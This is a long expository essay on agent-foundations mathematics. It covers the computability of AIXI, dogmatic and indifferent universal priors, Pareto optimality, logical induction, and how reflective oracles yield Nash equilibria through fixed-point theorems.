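# Uncomputable and intractable constructions in the theory of agents, and what they are worth

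## The constructions and the question of what they are worth

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what it is to reason well and to act well on that reasoning. Many of its main results are existence constructions, which prove that an object with certain properties exists, whether or not anyone can compute it in practice. The best known concern AIXI, reflective oracles and logical inductors. No program computes AIXI or a reflective oracle exactly, and the programs that exist for logical inductors are far too slow to use. Some researchers count these proofs among the few lasting results in the theory of agency. Others reply that the proofs show only that some idealized objects exist.

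The disagreement has affected funding. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, recommended $500,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers developed reflective oracles and logical induction. It had extensively reviewed five of what MIRI considered its best recent results, and it recommended the money "despite our strong reservations about MIRI's research". Those reservations are only weak evidence about any one construction because they concerned a whole research agenda.

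In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) defends proving theorems about agents without running experiments. He holds that agency does not depend on what the agent is made of, just as computation does not depend on what the computer is made of, and he doubts that Alan Turing needed experiments for his 1936 paper on computability. A commenter objected that a framework can be self-consistent and still predict nothing about real systems. The commenter added that computation may be unusually easy to formalize neatly, and that people remember the abstract mathematics that later proved useful and forget the rest. This last point seems right, and it weakens Altair's analogy because he picked a success. But it concerns how often abstract mathematics proves useful, so it cannot settle whether a particular theorem is useful, which depends on what the theorem is meant to be used for.

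### Three ideal reasoners

Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, proposed AIXI in 2000 as the ideal reinforcement learner, an agent that learns to act from the rewards it receives. Its beliefs come from a Solomonoff-type mixture, which averages the predictions of all programs and gives shorter programs more weight. It plans to maximize expected reward under those beliefs. AIXI is uncomputable, although the environments it considers are computable. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) therefore describes the agent as consisting of "a more powerful sort of stuff" than its world.

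This becomes a problem when two such agents meet, because each is part of the other's environment but outside the range of things the other can consider. Reflective oracles solve this. An oracle is an imagined device that a program can query for answers it could not compute itself. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that use the same oracle, and randomizes where a definite answer would contradict itself. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) use reflective oracles in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* to construct a class of strategies with a grain of truth, meaning that each player's prior gives positive weight to what the other players actually do.

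Logical inductors assign probabilities to mathematical statements. These are useful to a reasoner with limited time, who does not know, for example, whether a very distant decimal digit of π is a 3. Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI published the proposal in 2016, and Scott Aaronson, in *Stuff That's Happened*, describes it as a marketplace for "mathematical truth futures". The prices of mathematical sentences serve as their probabilities, and no efficiently computable trading strategy can exploit the prices.

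### Degrees of computability

Leike and Hutter (2015) remark in *On the Computability of AIXI* that "not all incomputabilities are equal". A program may still be able to approach an uncomputable ideal, and how closely it can do so depends on the ideal's level in a hierarchy of computability. The first four levels below follow Wyeth and colleagues' definitions.

| Level | What a program can deliver | Example |
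|---|---|---|
| Computable | The exact value | Whether a number is prime |
| Estimable | A value within any margin of error chosen in advance | The number π |
| Lower semicomputable | Rising values that converge to the true one, with no bound on the remaining gap | The probability a Solomonoff mixture gives to a string of symbols |
| Limit-computable | Guesses that converge from any direction, with no sign of when they have arrived | The probability a Solomonoff mixture gives to the next symbol |
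| Beyond limit-computable | No guarantee of converging guesses | Whether a program halts on every input |

Every estimable quantity is also lower semicomputable. Subtracting the known margin of error from each estimate and keeping the highest result so far gives a rising sequence that converges to the quantity. The converse is false, and the halting problem is the standard counterexample.

A program could check the even numbers from 4 upwards and halt at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Nobody knows whether it would ever halt. We can run it one step at a time, guessing "does not halt" at first and changing the guess to "halts" if the program halts. The guess changes at most once, so it eventually settles on the right answer whether or not the program halts. But after a trillion steps without halting, an observer who has only the run to go by cannot tell a program that will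 run for ever from one that will halt on the next step.

A cleverer observer might do better with this program, but no method works for all programs. A general rule for recognising the final guess would give us a program that decides whether any given program halts, and Turing proved that no such program exists. If there were such a decider, one could write a program that runs the decider on its own code and does the opposite, looping if the decider outputs "halts" and halting if it outputs "does not halt", so the decider would be wrong in both cases.

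If 0 stands for "does not halt" and 1 for "halts", the guess in this example can only increase, so it approximates the answer from below and halting is lower semicomputable. At the limit-computable level, guesses may go back and forth any finite number of times. This happens when a Solomonoff mixture predicts the next symbol. The prediction is the probability of the longer string divided by the probability of the shorter one. A program can approach both probabilities from below, but their quotient may rise or fall as both increase.

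Theorists use oracles, hypothetical devices that nobody proposes to build, to measure how far a problem is from being computable. A halting oracle answers every question of the form "does this program halt?", and a program that can query it can decide any limit-computable yes-or-no question. But the oracle cannot determine whether programs that query it will themselves halt. A stronger oracle can, but it cannot do the same for programs that query it, and so on without end. The resulting scale is called the arithmetical hierarchy. Deciding whether an ordinary program halts on every possible input, for example, requires the second oracle in the series.

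Leike and Hutter hold that any ideal of a perfect agent has to be limit-computable, because this is the highest level that an ordinary machine can approximate, and an ideal above it would be "useless to guide practical research". AIXI, as Hutter first defined it, fails this test. One reason is that two actions may have exactly the same value, and detecting such a tie is harder than breaking it. They prove that AIXI passes if it only has to choose an action within a small margin of the best one.

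### Uncomputable and intractable

Many computable problems cannot be solved in practice. Exhaustive search of the game tree would yield perfect play in chess or go, but no computer could finish it. Such problems are intractable, meaning that programs can solve them but no known program does so in feasible time. A problem is uncomputable when no program can solve it, however long it runs.

Limiting the horizon of an uncomputable planning problem can make it computable but intractable. When an agent sees only part of the state of the world, no program can solve its planning problem in general over an unlimited horizon, according to results that Leike and Hutter cite. If the number of steps is fixed and modest, programs can solve it, but deciding whether some plan reaches a given expected reward is PSPACE-complete. That makes it one of the hardest problems that a machine with a reasonable amount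 of memory can solve, and the known methods can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

Logical induction is computable but intractable. The abstract of the 2016 paper, quoted in the reading companion *logical induction incomplete*, describes "a computable algorithm" that refines its probabilities over time, and Garrabrant and his colleagues construct one. More hardware or a better method might in principle make something like it practical. Neither helps when a construction is uncomputable, and the theorist then has to settle for a narrower class of cases or, as with AIXI, a slightly worse action.

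### Why self-reference calls for fixed points

In the theory of computation, some impossibility proofs use a program that does the opposite of whatever a predictor forecasts. Agents face a milder form of this problem all the time. What one agent does depends on what others expect of it, and their expectations depend on what it does. An expectation is therefore accurate only if it still holds after the agent has responded to it.

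Suppose a city publishes a daily forecast of the share of commuters who will drive over a bridge. If the forecast is 0 per cent, commuters expect the bridge to be empty and 80 per cent of them drive. If it is 100 per cent, only 20 per cent drive, and between these extremes the response falls in a straight line. A forecast of 50 per cent is correct, because exactly 50 per cent of commuters then drive. Any other forecast leads commuters to respond in a way that makes it wrong.

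That forecast is a fixed point of the map from forecasts to responses, meaning that the map sends it to itself. Fixed-point theorems give conditions under which a map has such a point. For a single percentage, the response cannot be lower than a forecast of 0 or higher than a forecast of 100, so if it changes continuously with the forecast, the two must be equal somewhere in that range. L. E. J. Brouwer proved a version for any finite number of quantities, provided that they range over a closed, bounded region without dents or holes.

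The argument depends on continuity. If every commuter drives when the forecast is 50 per cent or less and none does when it is higher, no forecast comes true. Similarly, neither "yes" nor "no" correctly predicts the contrary program. Randomized answers can make a correct prediction possible because they allow values between yes and no. Reflective oracles use this idea, and Wyeth and colleagues describe them as selecting a commonly known fixed point for players' beliefs about one another. In 1950, John Nash had used a fixed-point theorem to show that every finite game has an equilibrium, a choice of strategy for each player such that no player gains by changing theirs alone. Garrabrant and colleagues use Brouwer's theorem to set the prices in their market, where the traders' orders depend on the prices and the prices must limit what traders can gain from those orders.

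A fixed-point theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists but does not locate it. If the point is a single percentage, it can easily be approximated by repeatedly halving the range that contains it. No known general method is fast when there are many quantities, and a class of search problems called PPAD captures much of this difficulty.

### Three claims about their worth

At minimum, an existence construction shows that a set of requirements can be met together, even if no one can run the resulting object. Requirements that seem reasonable can be hard to combine. One such set requires that players in a game reason as good Bayesians, that each choose a best strategy given its beliefs, and that no player rule out what the others actually do. Wyeth and colleagues point to several impossibility results for combinations of this sort, and before reflective oracles, only small classes of strategies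 were known to have the required property.

A more ambitious claim is that the ideal guides bounded designs, meaning agents or algorithms that run on finite hardware in feasible time. Supporting this claim takes more than an existence proof or limit-computability. A critic of logical induction, posting as IAFF User 240, illustrates this by comparing two ways of finding a root of a function. Newton's method roughly doubles the number of correct digits at each step near a well-behaved root, while the other method lists the rational numbers in an arbitrary order and tries them one at a time. Both eventually come as close to the root as anyone likes, so convergence alone does not distinguish them, but only Newton's method is useful to an engineer. A reply in the thread *some criticisms of the logical induction paper* addresses a different comparison, between the logical induction algorithm and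 a robot author that produces every possible string of characters in an arbitrary order. According to the reply, this comparison overlooks that simpler trading strategies should tend to be more useful, and efficient analogues of logical induction ought to exist for some large and natural class of problems. That may be right, but the same reply concedes that nobody knows these analogues yet, so the guidance is still only a hope.

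An ideal can also give a weaker kind of guidance without being approximated. Cole Wyeth, in *responses to all criticisms of aixi*, grants that many complaints about AIXI are roughly correct but objects that they are too informal to learn from. He argues that if AIXI fails as a model of a machine that is part of its own environment, we should be able to learn about such machines from exactly how it fails. Demski and Garrabrant use AIXI in much this way, as a foil. Because its definition is exact, they can identify the assumption that breaks, which is that the agent is cleanly separated from the world.

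The third claim is that results about the ideal agent transfer, at least roughly, to systems built or trained in practice, and in particular to trained neural networks. A commenter on Wyeth's post points out that one can prove things about approximations of AIXI instead of AIXI itself, but the proofs will be specific to those approximations, and carrying a result from one to another takes additional theorems. (The same commenter also holds that uncomputability puts a contradiction into any proof about AIXI, which is mistaken, since mathematicians routinely prove consistent theorems about uncomputable objects.) Transfer is even harder to establish for a trained network, because its designers choose an architecture, data and a training objective, and nobody writes the resulting behaviour to satisfy a theorist's definition. Someone has to show that the network meets the theorem's conditions,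 or comes close enough for the conclusion to hold.

Not every defender of the constructions makes this last claim. Altair wrote in 2025 that he could not usefully experiment on existing models because they did not display the phenomenon he was studying. His critic took this as an admission of failure and asked why a theory that did not explain present systems or humans should be any more reliable for the first powerful ones. That is a fair challenge to anyone who expects the theory to apply to future machines, but it does not affect whether a list of requirements is consistent, which a theorist can establish without making any prediction.

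Each claim therefore needs its own evidence. A proof of consistency may use an object so unlike any runnable program that designers learn nothing from it. An ideal may suggest a good algorithm even if the networks people actually train work differently. Training might also produce a network that approximates a Solomonoff mixture although none of its designers had the mixture in mind, and a theorem about the ideal could then help to explain that network.

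## AIXI and how much of its claimed optimality holds

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, presented AIXI as apparently the first "sound and complete theory of a universal optimal rational agent". He argued that no other agent could do at least as well in every environment and better in some, that AIXI was the most intelligent agent on a formal measure, and that it was probably optimal in stronger senses too. He later withdrew much of this in a paper with his doctoral student Jan Leike, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), where they concluded that "no nontrivial and non-subjective optimality results for AIXI remain". The problem is the agent's prior, the weights it gives to possible environments before it has any experience.

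### The formula

AIXI interacts with its environment in cycles. In cycle $k$ it takes an action $a_k$, and the environment returns an observation $o_k$ and a numerical reward $r_k$. Nothing else passes between them. A robot's action might be a limb movement and its observation a camera image. In chess, the reward could be 0 until the game ends, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. The simplest version of AIXI runs for $m$ cycles and tries to collect as much total reward as it can.

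The agent does not know which environment it is in, so it considers every program that could be producing what it sees. Each program $q$ takes the agent's actions as input and outputs observations and rewards. It runs on a universal machine $U$, which can run any program. Choosing $U$ is like choosing a programming language. If $q$ is $\ell(q)$ bits long, its weight is $2^{-\ell(q)}$, the chance of writing it by tossing a coin for each bit. A 10-bit program therefore starts with four times the weight of a 12-bit one. Noisy environments need no separate treatment, because a mixture of deterministic programs can reproduce their behaviour.

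Hutter writes the agent's choice in cycle $k$ in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $a_k$ | The action in the current cycle |
| $o_k r_k$ | The observation and reward that follow it |
| $m$ | The last cycle of the agent's life |
| $U(q, a_1 \ldots a_m)$ | What the machine $U$ outputs when it runs program $q$ on the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$ |
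| $2^{-\ell(q)}$ | The weight of a program that is $\ell(q)$ bits long |
| $\sum_{q\,:\,\ldots}$ | The total weight of all programs that output exactly this series of observations and rewards |
| $[r_k + \cdots + r_m]$ | The total reward from now to the end |
| $\sum_{o_k r_k}$ | A sum over everything the environment might return in cycle $k$ |
| $\max_{a_m}$ | The highest value that any action in cycle $m$ can give |
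| $\arg\max_{a_k}$ | The action that gives the highest value in cycle $k$ |

The equation is easiest to read from the right. The last sum gives the weight of one complete history, past and future. A program that contradicts what the agent has already seen adds nothing to this sum, and AIXI learns entirely by eliminating such programs. The square bracket gives the reward that the history would bring from now on. The remaining sums and maxima work backwards from the last cycle to the present, averaging over what the environment might return and then picking the best action in each cycle. Dividing by the total weight of the surviving programs would turn the weights into probabilities, but the divisor is the same for every action, so it cannot change the choice.

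Suppose the agent can pull one of two levers in each cycle, and the left lever always gives a reward of 0.5. Only two programs are still consistent with the agent's history. In the 12-bit program the right lever always gives 1, and in the 10-bit program it always gives 0. Their weights are in the ratio 1 to 4, so their probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. If only one cycle remains, the agent expects a reward of 0.2 from the right lever, so it pulls the left.

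Over a lifetime of ten cycles, always pulling the left lever earns a total reward of 5. Pulling the right lever once would reveal which program is true. With probability 0.2, the agent finds that the right lever gives reward and collects 10 in all. With probability 0.8, it gets nothing in the first cycle, goes back to the left lever and collects 4.5. The average is 5.6, so AIXI tries the right lever without needing a separate drive to explore. Exploring raises the expected total because the agent can choose its later actions after seeing the earlier rewards, which is why the maxima and sums in the formula have to alternate.

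### How closely a program can approach AIXI

Hutter described the actions in this formula as limit-computable, since a program can approximate every quantity in it. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter showed that this does not follow, because the choice between actions need not be limit-computable even when their values are. With four cycles to live in the lever example, both levers are worth exactly 2. In the full mixture a program can only approximate such values, and which lever has the slightly higher estimate may keep switching forever, even while both estimates converge to 2.

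Allowing a small margin of error removes the difficulty because a program can keep its current choice unless another action looks better by more than the margin. Once the estimates are accurate enough, each further switch is a real improvement, so the program must eventually stop switching.

A different problem affects versions of AIXI that have no last cycle. These versions discount later rewards more heavily so that the total stays finite. But some programs in the mixture stop producing output at some point, as if the world had ended, and Hutter's original definition of value for this case counts rewards only in histories that continue for ever. Leike and Hutter give an example in which one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the world, while the other gives a tiny reward once and nothing afterwards, in a world that continues. The original agent chooses the tiny reward. Leike and Hutter's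 revised definition counts every reward the agent receives, which fixes the mistake and makes the values easier to approximate.

The table shows which oracle in the arithmetical hierarchy is enough to compute each version. The halting oracle is the first in the hierarchy.

| Version of AIXI | Exactly the best action | Within a small margin of the best |
|---|---|---|
| Original definition, no last cycle | Third oracle | Second oracle |
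| Original definition, fixed lifetime | Second oracle | Halting oracle (limit-computable) |
| Revised definition, either case | Second oracle | Halting oracle (limit-computable) |

These are upper limits, and some versions may be easier to compute on some machines. But Leike and Hutter prove that on at least one universal machine, the original agent with no last cycle is not limit-computable even within a margin. Such an agent needs both the revised definition and the margin, and with them it meets Leike and Hutter's requirement that any ideal be limit-computable. The margin is a small concession, because it may shrink towards zero over time at any computable rate.

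No version of AIXI is computable, whichever universal machine is used to define it. Suppose a program could compute AIXI's actions. Someone could then write an environment that runs this program, gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what the program does, and gives a reward of 1 in every cycle after the agent first does anything else. AIXI would receive no reward there and would learn to expect none. But this environment is one of the programs in AIXI's mixture, and since it fits everything the agent has seen, its weight never falls below its starting value. Once AIXI's expected reward fell below that weight, deviating would look better, because in this environment it would bring a reward of 1 in every later cycle. AIXI would then deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its actions.

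### Every policy is Pareto optimal

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history. It is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter later showed that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, including the policy of doing nothing.

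If a rival policy gets more reward than a given policy in some environment, there must be a first history after which the two act differently. Another environment can reproduce this history and then give a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes the original policy's action, and 0 forever if it takes any other. The original policy does better there, so the rival does not do at least as well everywhere. This environment only has to store one finite history and one action, so it is computable even if the policy is not. It also has only finitely many states, so restricting the class to finite worlds would not make Pareto optimality any more informative.

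The proof works because Pareto optimality does not depend on how plausible an environment is. The policy of doing nothing is Pareto optimal as long as there is one environment, however contrived, in which it earns more reward than any other policy. Ranking AIXI above that policy requires giving some environments more weight than others. AIXI does so through its prior, which depends on the choice of universal machine.

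### Dogmatic priors

According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), theorists had conjectured that AIXI would eventually act optimally in any computable environment. Laurent Orseau had shown by 2010 that it does not always do so. Leike and Hutter went further and showed that AIXI can be made to follow almost any policy by choosing a suitable universal machine.

Leike and Hutter start with a computable policy, such as always pulling the left lever. They then define an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture while the agent follows the policy, but pays 0 for ever ("hell") once the agent deviates. The new prior gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and multiplies the ordinary mixture by ε/2, where ε is a small positive number. Every computable environment still has positive weight, so the result is still a universal mixture, and some universal machine generates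 it. They call the prior dogmatic because the prospect of hell keeps the agent following an arbitrary policy.

Let ε be 0.01, so that the punishing environment has 100 times the weight of the ordinary mixture. In the lever example with ten cycles remaining, the left lever is still worth 5. Trying the right lever was worth 5.6 under the ordinary mixture, but the agent now gives that mixture a probability of about 0.01 and expects no reward otherwise. Trying the right lever is therefore worth about 0.055, so AIXI pulls the left.

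Both hypotheses predict the same rewards from the left lever, so Bayes' rule leaves the odds at 100 to 1 however many times the agent pulls it. If the right lever gives a reward of 1 every time, AIXI will get half the reward it could have had and never find out. AIXI is certain to follow the policy as long as the policy's expected reward under the ordinary mixture is more than ε, on a scale where 1 is the highest possible reward. It might try something else only when its prospects are already so poor that it has very little to lose.

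AIXI can therefore fail at simple tasks. Suppose it earns a reward for each correct prediction of the next bit in a sequence, and its prior is dogmatic about a policy that gets every third bit right. It will do worse than random guessing. With other dogmatic priors, it can keep playing a poor slot machine or repeat a loop forever, as long as doing so earns some reward. An agent that cares only about the next reward avoids the problem in the prediction task, because expected losses in the distant future don't affect its choices.

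Uncomputability does not cause any of this, so a faster computer would not fix a dogmatic agent. Leike and Hutter point out that any Bayesian agent in an environment that responds to its actions is vulnerable if we can choose its prior freely. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) later adapted the proof by pairing each environment with a twin that punishes the agent, and this version also covers sets of environments that do not include their own mixture.

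A second construction makes AIXI indifferent to what it does. It applies to an agent with a fixed lifetime of $m$ cycles and two possible actions. The universal machine treats the first $m$ bits of each program as a key, and swaps the agent's action in each cycle where the key has a 1. All keys have equal weight, so whatever the agent does, the underlying environment is equally likely to receive either action. Every policy then has the same expected reward, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. Leike and Hutter consider this machine unnatural, since all its programs are longer than $m$ bits, and a longer-lived agent would need a different machine.

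### Intelligence relative to a machine

These priors also affect the claim that AIXI is the most intelligent agent. Shane Legg and Hutter had defined intelligence in 2007 as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Formally, a policy $\pi$ scores

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu V_\nu^\pi,$$

where $w_\nu$ is the prior weight of environment $\nu$ and $V_\nu^\pi$ is the reward that the policy can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. AIXI maximizes exactly this average, so it gets the highest score by definition, provided that the same machine supplies the weights for the agent and for the test.

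If the machines differ, the result can be almost the reverse. Leike and Hutter prove that for any version of the test, some AIXI scores as close to the minimum as one likes. They also prove that for any computable policy, some version of the test gives it nearly the maximum score. On one such test, doing nothing is almost the most intelligent behaviour possible. It is easy to rig a test against a particular AIXI by putting nearly all the weight on an environment where that AIXI's first action leads to a permanent reward of 0 and any other first action leads to a permanent reward of 1.

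Prediction without action is much less sensitive to the choice of universal machine. Changing the machine adds at most a constant to the bound on the number of mistakes a Solomonoff predictor makes on a computable sequence. Neth (2022) notes in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that different Solomonoff priors converge as data accumulate. A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it predicted, so it gets evidence against a false belief about that symbol. AIXI's actions affect which evidence it gets, so it can hold a false belief about an untried action forever.

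### Is a bad prior a defect?

Cole Wyeth answered this criticism in January 2025. He accepts the theorems but does not see them as an obstacle to the theory. In his view, there is no prior of pure ignorance, because a concept can be simple in one language and complicated in another, so choosing a universal machine already puts some knowledge into the agent. He also thinks an agent that considers exploration too risky is right not to explore. Wyeth adds that AIXI still learns to predict correctly on the path it follows, so its owner could correct its misconceptions by giving it a suitable history of interaction as data. He thinks this is the best one can expect of a general agent.

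Wyeth's defence of caution seems right. Suppose an agent could be in either of two worlds, one where pulling the right lever always gives a reward of 1 and one where pulling it ends all reward for ever. The worlds look identical until the agent pulls that lever. If it never does, it misses half the reward available in the safe world, but if it does, it loses all future reward in the dangerous one. No policy does well in both, so any designer has to judge which world is more likely. Extra exploration does not remove the need for that judgement. The agent BayesExp explores enough for its average performance to approach the best possible in every computable environment, but Leike and Hutter observe that it must take actions it believes are very likely to lose it a great deal of reward.

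What the machine puts in is not necessarily knowledge, however, because a prior can encode a false belief as easily as a true one. A person who avoids a lever because others have died after pulling it is being prudent. The dogmatic agent behaves the same way, but its prior encodes a belief about the right lever that no evidence supports.

The claim about correct prediction is also true, but it covers only AIXI's estimate of the reward from its own policy, which converges to the true value. In the lever example, AIXI correctly predicts 0.5 from the left lever but remains completely wrong about the right one.

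Supplying data does help there. If the owner makes the agent pull the right lever once and the reward is 1, the punishing environment's prediction is false and that environment drops out of the mixture. But a participant in the forum thread *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid* doubts that forced exploration can correct bad priors in general, because such priors may include environments that the training period cannot rule out and that cause disaster later. For example, a prior might give most of its weight to a world where punishment for pulling the right lever starts only in cycle 1,001, which a thousand cycles of training would not contradict. The same participant argues that an agent with a good prior would explore sensibly without being forced. If the participant is right, supplied data can remove particular false beliefs that the owner thinks to test, but the agent still needs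 a reasonable prior.

### What "optimal" still means

AIXI remains Bayes-optimal, meaning that no policy has a higher expected reward under AIXI's own prior. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) still describes it this way. Bayes-optimality specifies how an agent with given beliefs should trade immediate reward against information, but we cannot infer from it how well AIXI would do in any particular world, including ours, unless we also know that its prior suits that world. Leike and Hutter allow that AIXI may still serve as a gold standard for AI, but they call it a relative theory because it depends on the choice of universal Turing machine.

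Stronger guarantees hold in narrower settings, such as the class of ergodic Markov decision processes. In these environments the agent sees the full current state, earlier history has no further effect on what happens next, and the agent can always get back from any state to any other. If the agent also looks further and further ahead as time passes, the Bayes-optimal policy eventually performs as well as the best policy for the true environment. Even a dogmatic prior cannot prevent this, because no environment in the class contains a hell that the agent can't leave. But an agent designed for this class is no longer universal, and many real environments allow mistakes that nobody can undo.

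Another way to make AIXI less dependent on an arbitrary choice of universal machine would be to find a natural one. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the stationary distribution his method required does not exist. One could instead require short translations between the chosen machine and some standard one. This would exclude the indifferent machine for a long-lived agent, since the known translation takes $m$ bits, but it would not exclude every dogmatic machine. With ε at 0.01, seven extra bits are enough to run the standard machine's programs on the dogmatic one. In the other direction, the translation consists mainly of descriptions of the standard machine and the favoured policy, and a policy such as "always pull the left lever" takes few bits to describe. As Leike and Hutter also note, the requirement only shifts the problem to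 choosing the standard machine.

The same problem affects attempts to explain machine learning by the simplicity of real-world data. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) responds to one such explanation by asking "low complexity relative to what, and why". For prediction, the choice of machine matters less as data accumulates. An agent may never gather the data it needs for this to happen, so a designer who uses AIXI as a guide must justify the prior on other grounds.

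## Reflective oracles and agents that can predict their equals

In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first player wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each has the other's source code. If the first is going to show heads, the second can work this out and will show tails. But the first can work that out too and will switch to tails. For any pair of moves, the loser would have foreseen the result and moved differently.

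If two players each try to predict the other by running its program, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and neither ever moves. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) quotes the game theorist Ken Binmore, who argued in 1987 that a machine can predict its opponents perfectly only if it does not take part in the game. Giving the players a halting oracle does not help, because it cannot answer questions about players that query it.

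AIXI has a similar difficulty, since its hypotheses include no world that contains a second AIXI. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015) called this "a pretty fundamental flaw" in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, because real environments contain other systems as powerful as the agent.

Classical game theory avoids the regress by assuming that players choose a Nash equilibrium, which in matching pennies means that each player tosses a fair coin. But the theory has to specify the players separately from the rest of the world, and it does not explain why a player who reasons from evidence would reach the equilibrium. Fallenstein and colleagues wanted agents that could treat their opponents as an ordinary part of the environment, like rocks or clouds.

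### What a reflective oracle answers

A query to a reflective oracle is the question of whether a program $T$, run on an input $x$, outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$, where $p$ is a fraction between 0 and 1. The oracle answers 1 for yes and 0 for no. $T$ can toss coins and query the same oracle, even about itself.

If $T$ is certain to halt and output either 0 or 1, the oracle must answer 1 when the probability that $T$ outputs 1 is above $p$, and 0 when it is below. When the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may give either answer or choose at random, independently each time. For a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.7, a query at 0.6 always gets the answer 1, a query at 0.8 always gets 0, and a query at exactly 0.7 may get either.

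Some programs may run for ever without any output, and the definition has to cover them too. Write $\lambda_T^O(1\mid x)$ for the probability that $T$ outputs 1 on input $x$ when it can query the oracle $O$, and $\lambda_T^O(0\mid x)$ for the probability that it outputs 0. The oracle is reflective if, for every program and input, there is a cut-off $q$ such that

$$\lambda_T^O(1\mid x)\;\le\; q\;\le\; 1-\lambda_T^O(0\mid x),$$

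and the oracle answers 1 whenever $p<q$ and 0 whenever $p>q$. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never halts. Its cut-off may then lie anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5. In effect, the oracle shares out the missing 0.2 between the two outputs, which *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) calls completing the program.

A player can find the cut-off $q$ by repeated halving. It queries the oracle at 1/2, then at 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and after ten queries it knows $q$ to within a thousandth. It never has to run $T$, so it cannot get stuck in a simulation of a simulation.

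### A program that does the opposite

The obvious objection is that someone could write a program to prove the oracle wrong. Suppose a program $C$ queries the oracle about whether $C$ itself outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2. It then outputs 0 if the answer is 1 and 1 if the answer is 0, which makes any definite answer false.

Let $r$ be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so that $C$ outputs 1 with probability $1-r$. If $r<1/2$, then $C$ outputs 1 more than half the time, so the definition requires the oracle to always answer 1. But then $r=1$, which is a contradiction. If $r>1/2$, the same reasoning requires $r=0$, which is also a contradiction. If $r=1/2$, then $C$ outputs 1 exactly half the time, which is the cut-off at which the oracle may randomize. Every reflective oracle must therefore answer 1 to this query with probability 1/2.

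The coin is fair only because $C$ queries at 1/2. If $C$ queried at 0.3 instead, the oracle would have to answer 1 with probability 0.7, so that $C$ would output 1 with probability 0.3. The cut-off determines the oracle's bias here, because only one bias makes $C$ output 1 with exactly that probability.

### From single choices to equilibrium

An agent can make an optimal choice with a single query. Suppose it has two actions, and its expected rewards from them are $u_1$ and $u_0$, on a scale from 0 to 1. Fallenstein and colleagues write a comparison program that outputs 1 with probability

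$$\frac{u_1-u_0+1}{2}.$$

This is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better. The agent queries the oracle about the comparison program at $p=1/2$ and takes whichever action the oracle returns. If the actions are equally good, either answer is correct. The comparison program has to simulate the world, including the other agents in it, but each of those agents makes only one query and then acts, so the simulation finishes.

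In matching pennies, let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be the probabilities that the first and second players show heads. The first player wins with probability $h_2$ if it shows heads and $1-h_2$ if it shows tails, so its comparison program outputs 1, for heads, with probability $h_2$. The second player wants the coins to differ, so its comparison program outputs 1 with probability $1-h_1$. The oracle must therefore make the first player show heads if $h_2$ is above 1/2 and tails if it is below, and make the second show heads if $h_1$ is below 1/2 and tails if it is above. If $h_1$ were above 1/2, the second player would always show tails, and the first would then always show tails too, so $h_1$ would be 0, a contradiction. Similar reasoning rules out $h_1$ below 1/2 and any $h_2$ other than 1/2, so both players must show heads half the time.

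Fallenstein and colleagues prove that this holds for every game in which a finite number of players each choose once, simultaneously, from finitely many actions. Agents that choose this way always play a Nash equilibrium, and each equilibrium corresponds to at least one reflective oracle. The randomness in the players' strategies comes from the oracle's answers.

### Why such an oracle exists

Finding a consistent answer for one contrary program is easy, but a reflective oracle has to answer every query about every program, and the answers depend on one another. Fallenstein and colleagues show that such an oracle exists by describing it as a fixed point.

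Imagine two infinite tables. The answer table gives, for each query, the probability that the oracle answers 1. The output table gives a probability of outputting 1 for each program, and it has a separate entry for every state a program can reach while running. A rule then revises both tables:

- In the answer table, the entry for a query about $T$ at $p$ becomes 1 if the output table gives $T$ a probability above $p$, and 0 if it gives one below $p$. If the two are equal, the new entry may be any number from 0 to 1.
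- In the output table, a program that halts with output 1 gets the entry 1, and a program that halts with output 0 gets 0. Any other program takes one step, and its new entry is the old entry of the state it reaches. If the step is a coin toss or an oracle call, the new entry is the average over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. For an oracle call, those probabilities come from the answer table.

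A pair of tables is a fixed point if it is one of its own permitted revisions. Its answer table is then a reflective oracle. By following a program step by step, one can show that the program's entry in the output table satisfies the condition on the cut-off, because the entry is at least the probability that the program outputs 1 and at most the probability that it does not output 0.

Brouwer's theorem does not apply here, because the oracle's answer may jump from 0 to 1 as a program's probability crosses $p$. Fallenstein and colleagues instead use a generalization of Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which covers rules that permit a range of values. In the earlier bridge example, no forecast came true once the commuters' response jumped at 50 per cent. If any share of them may drive when the forecast is exactly 50 per cent, that forecast can come true. Similarly, the oracle's answers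 can be consistent because it may randomize when the probability equals $p$.

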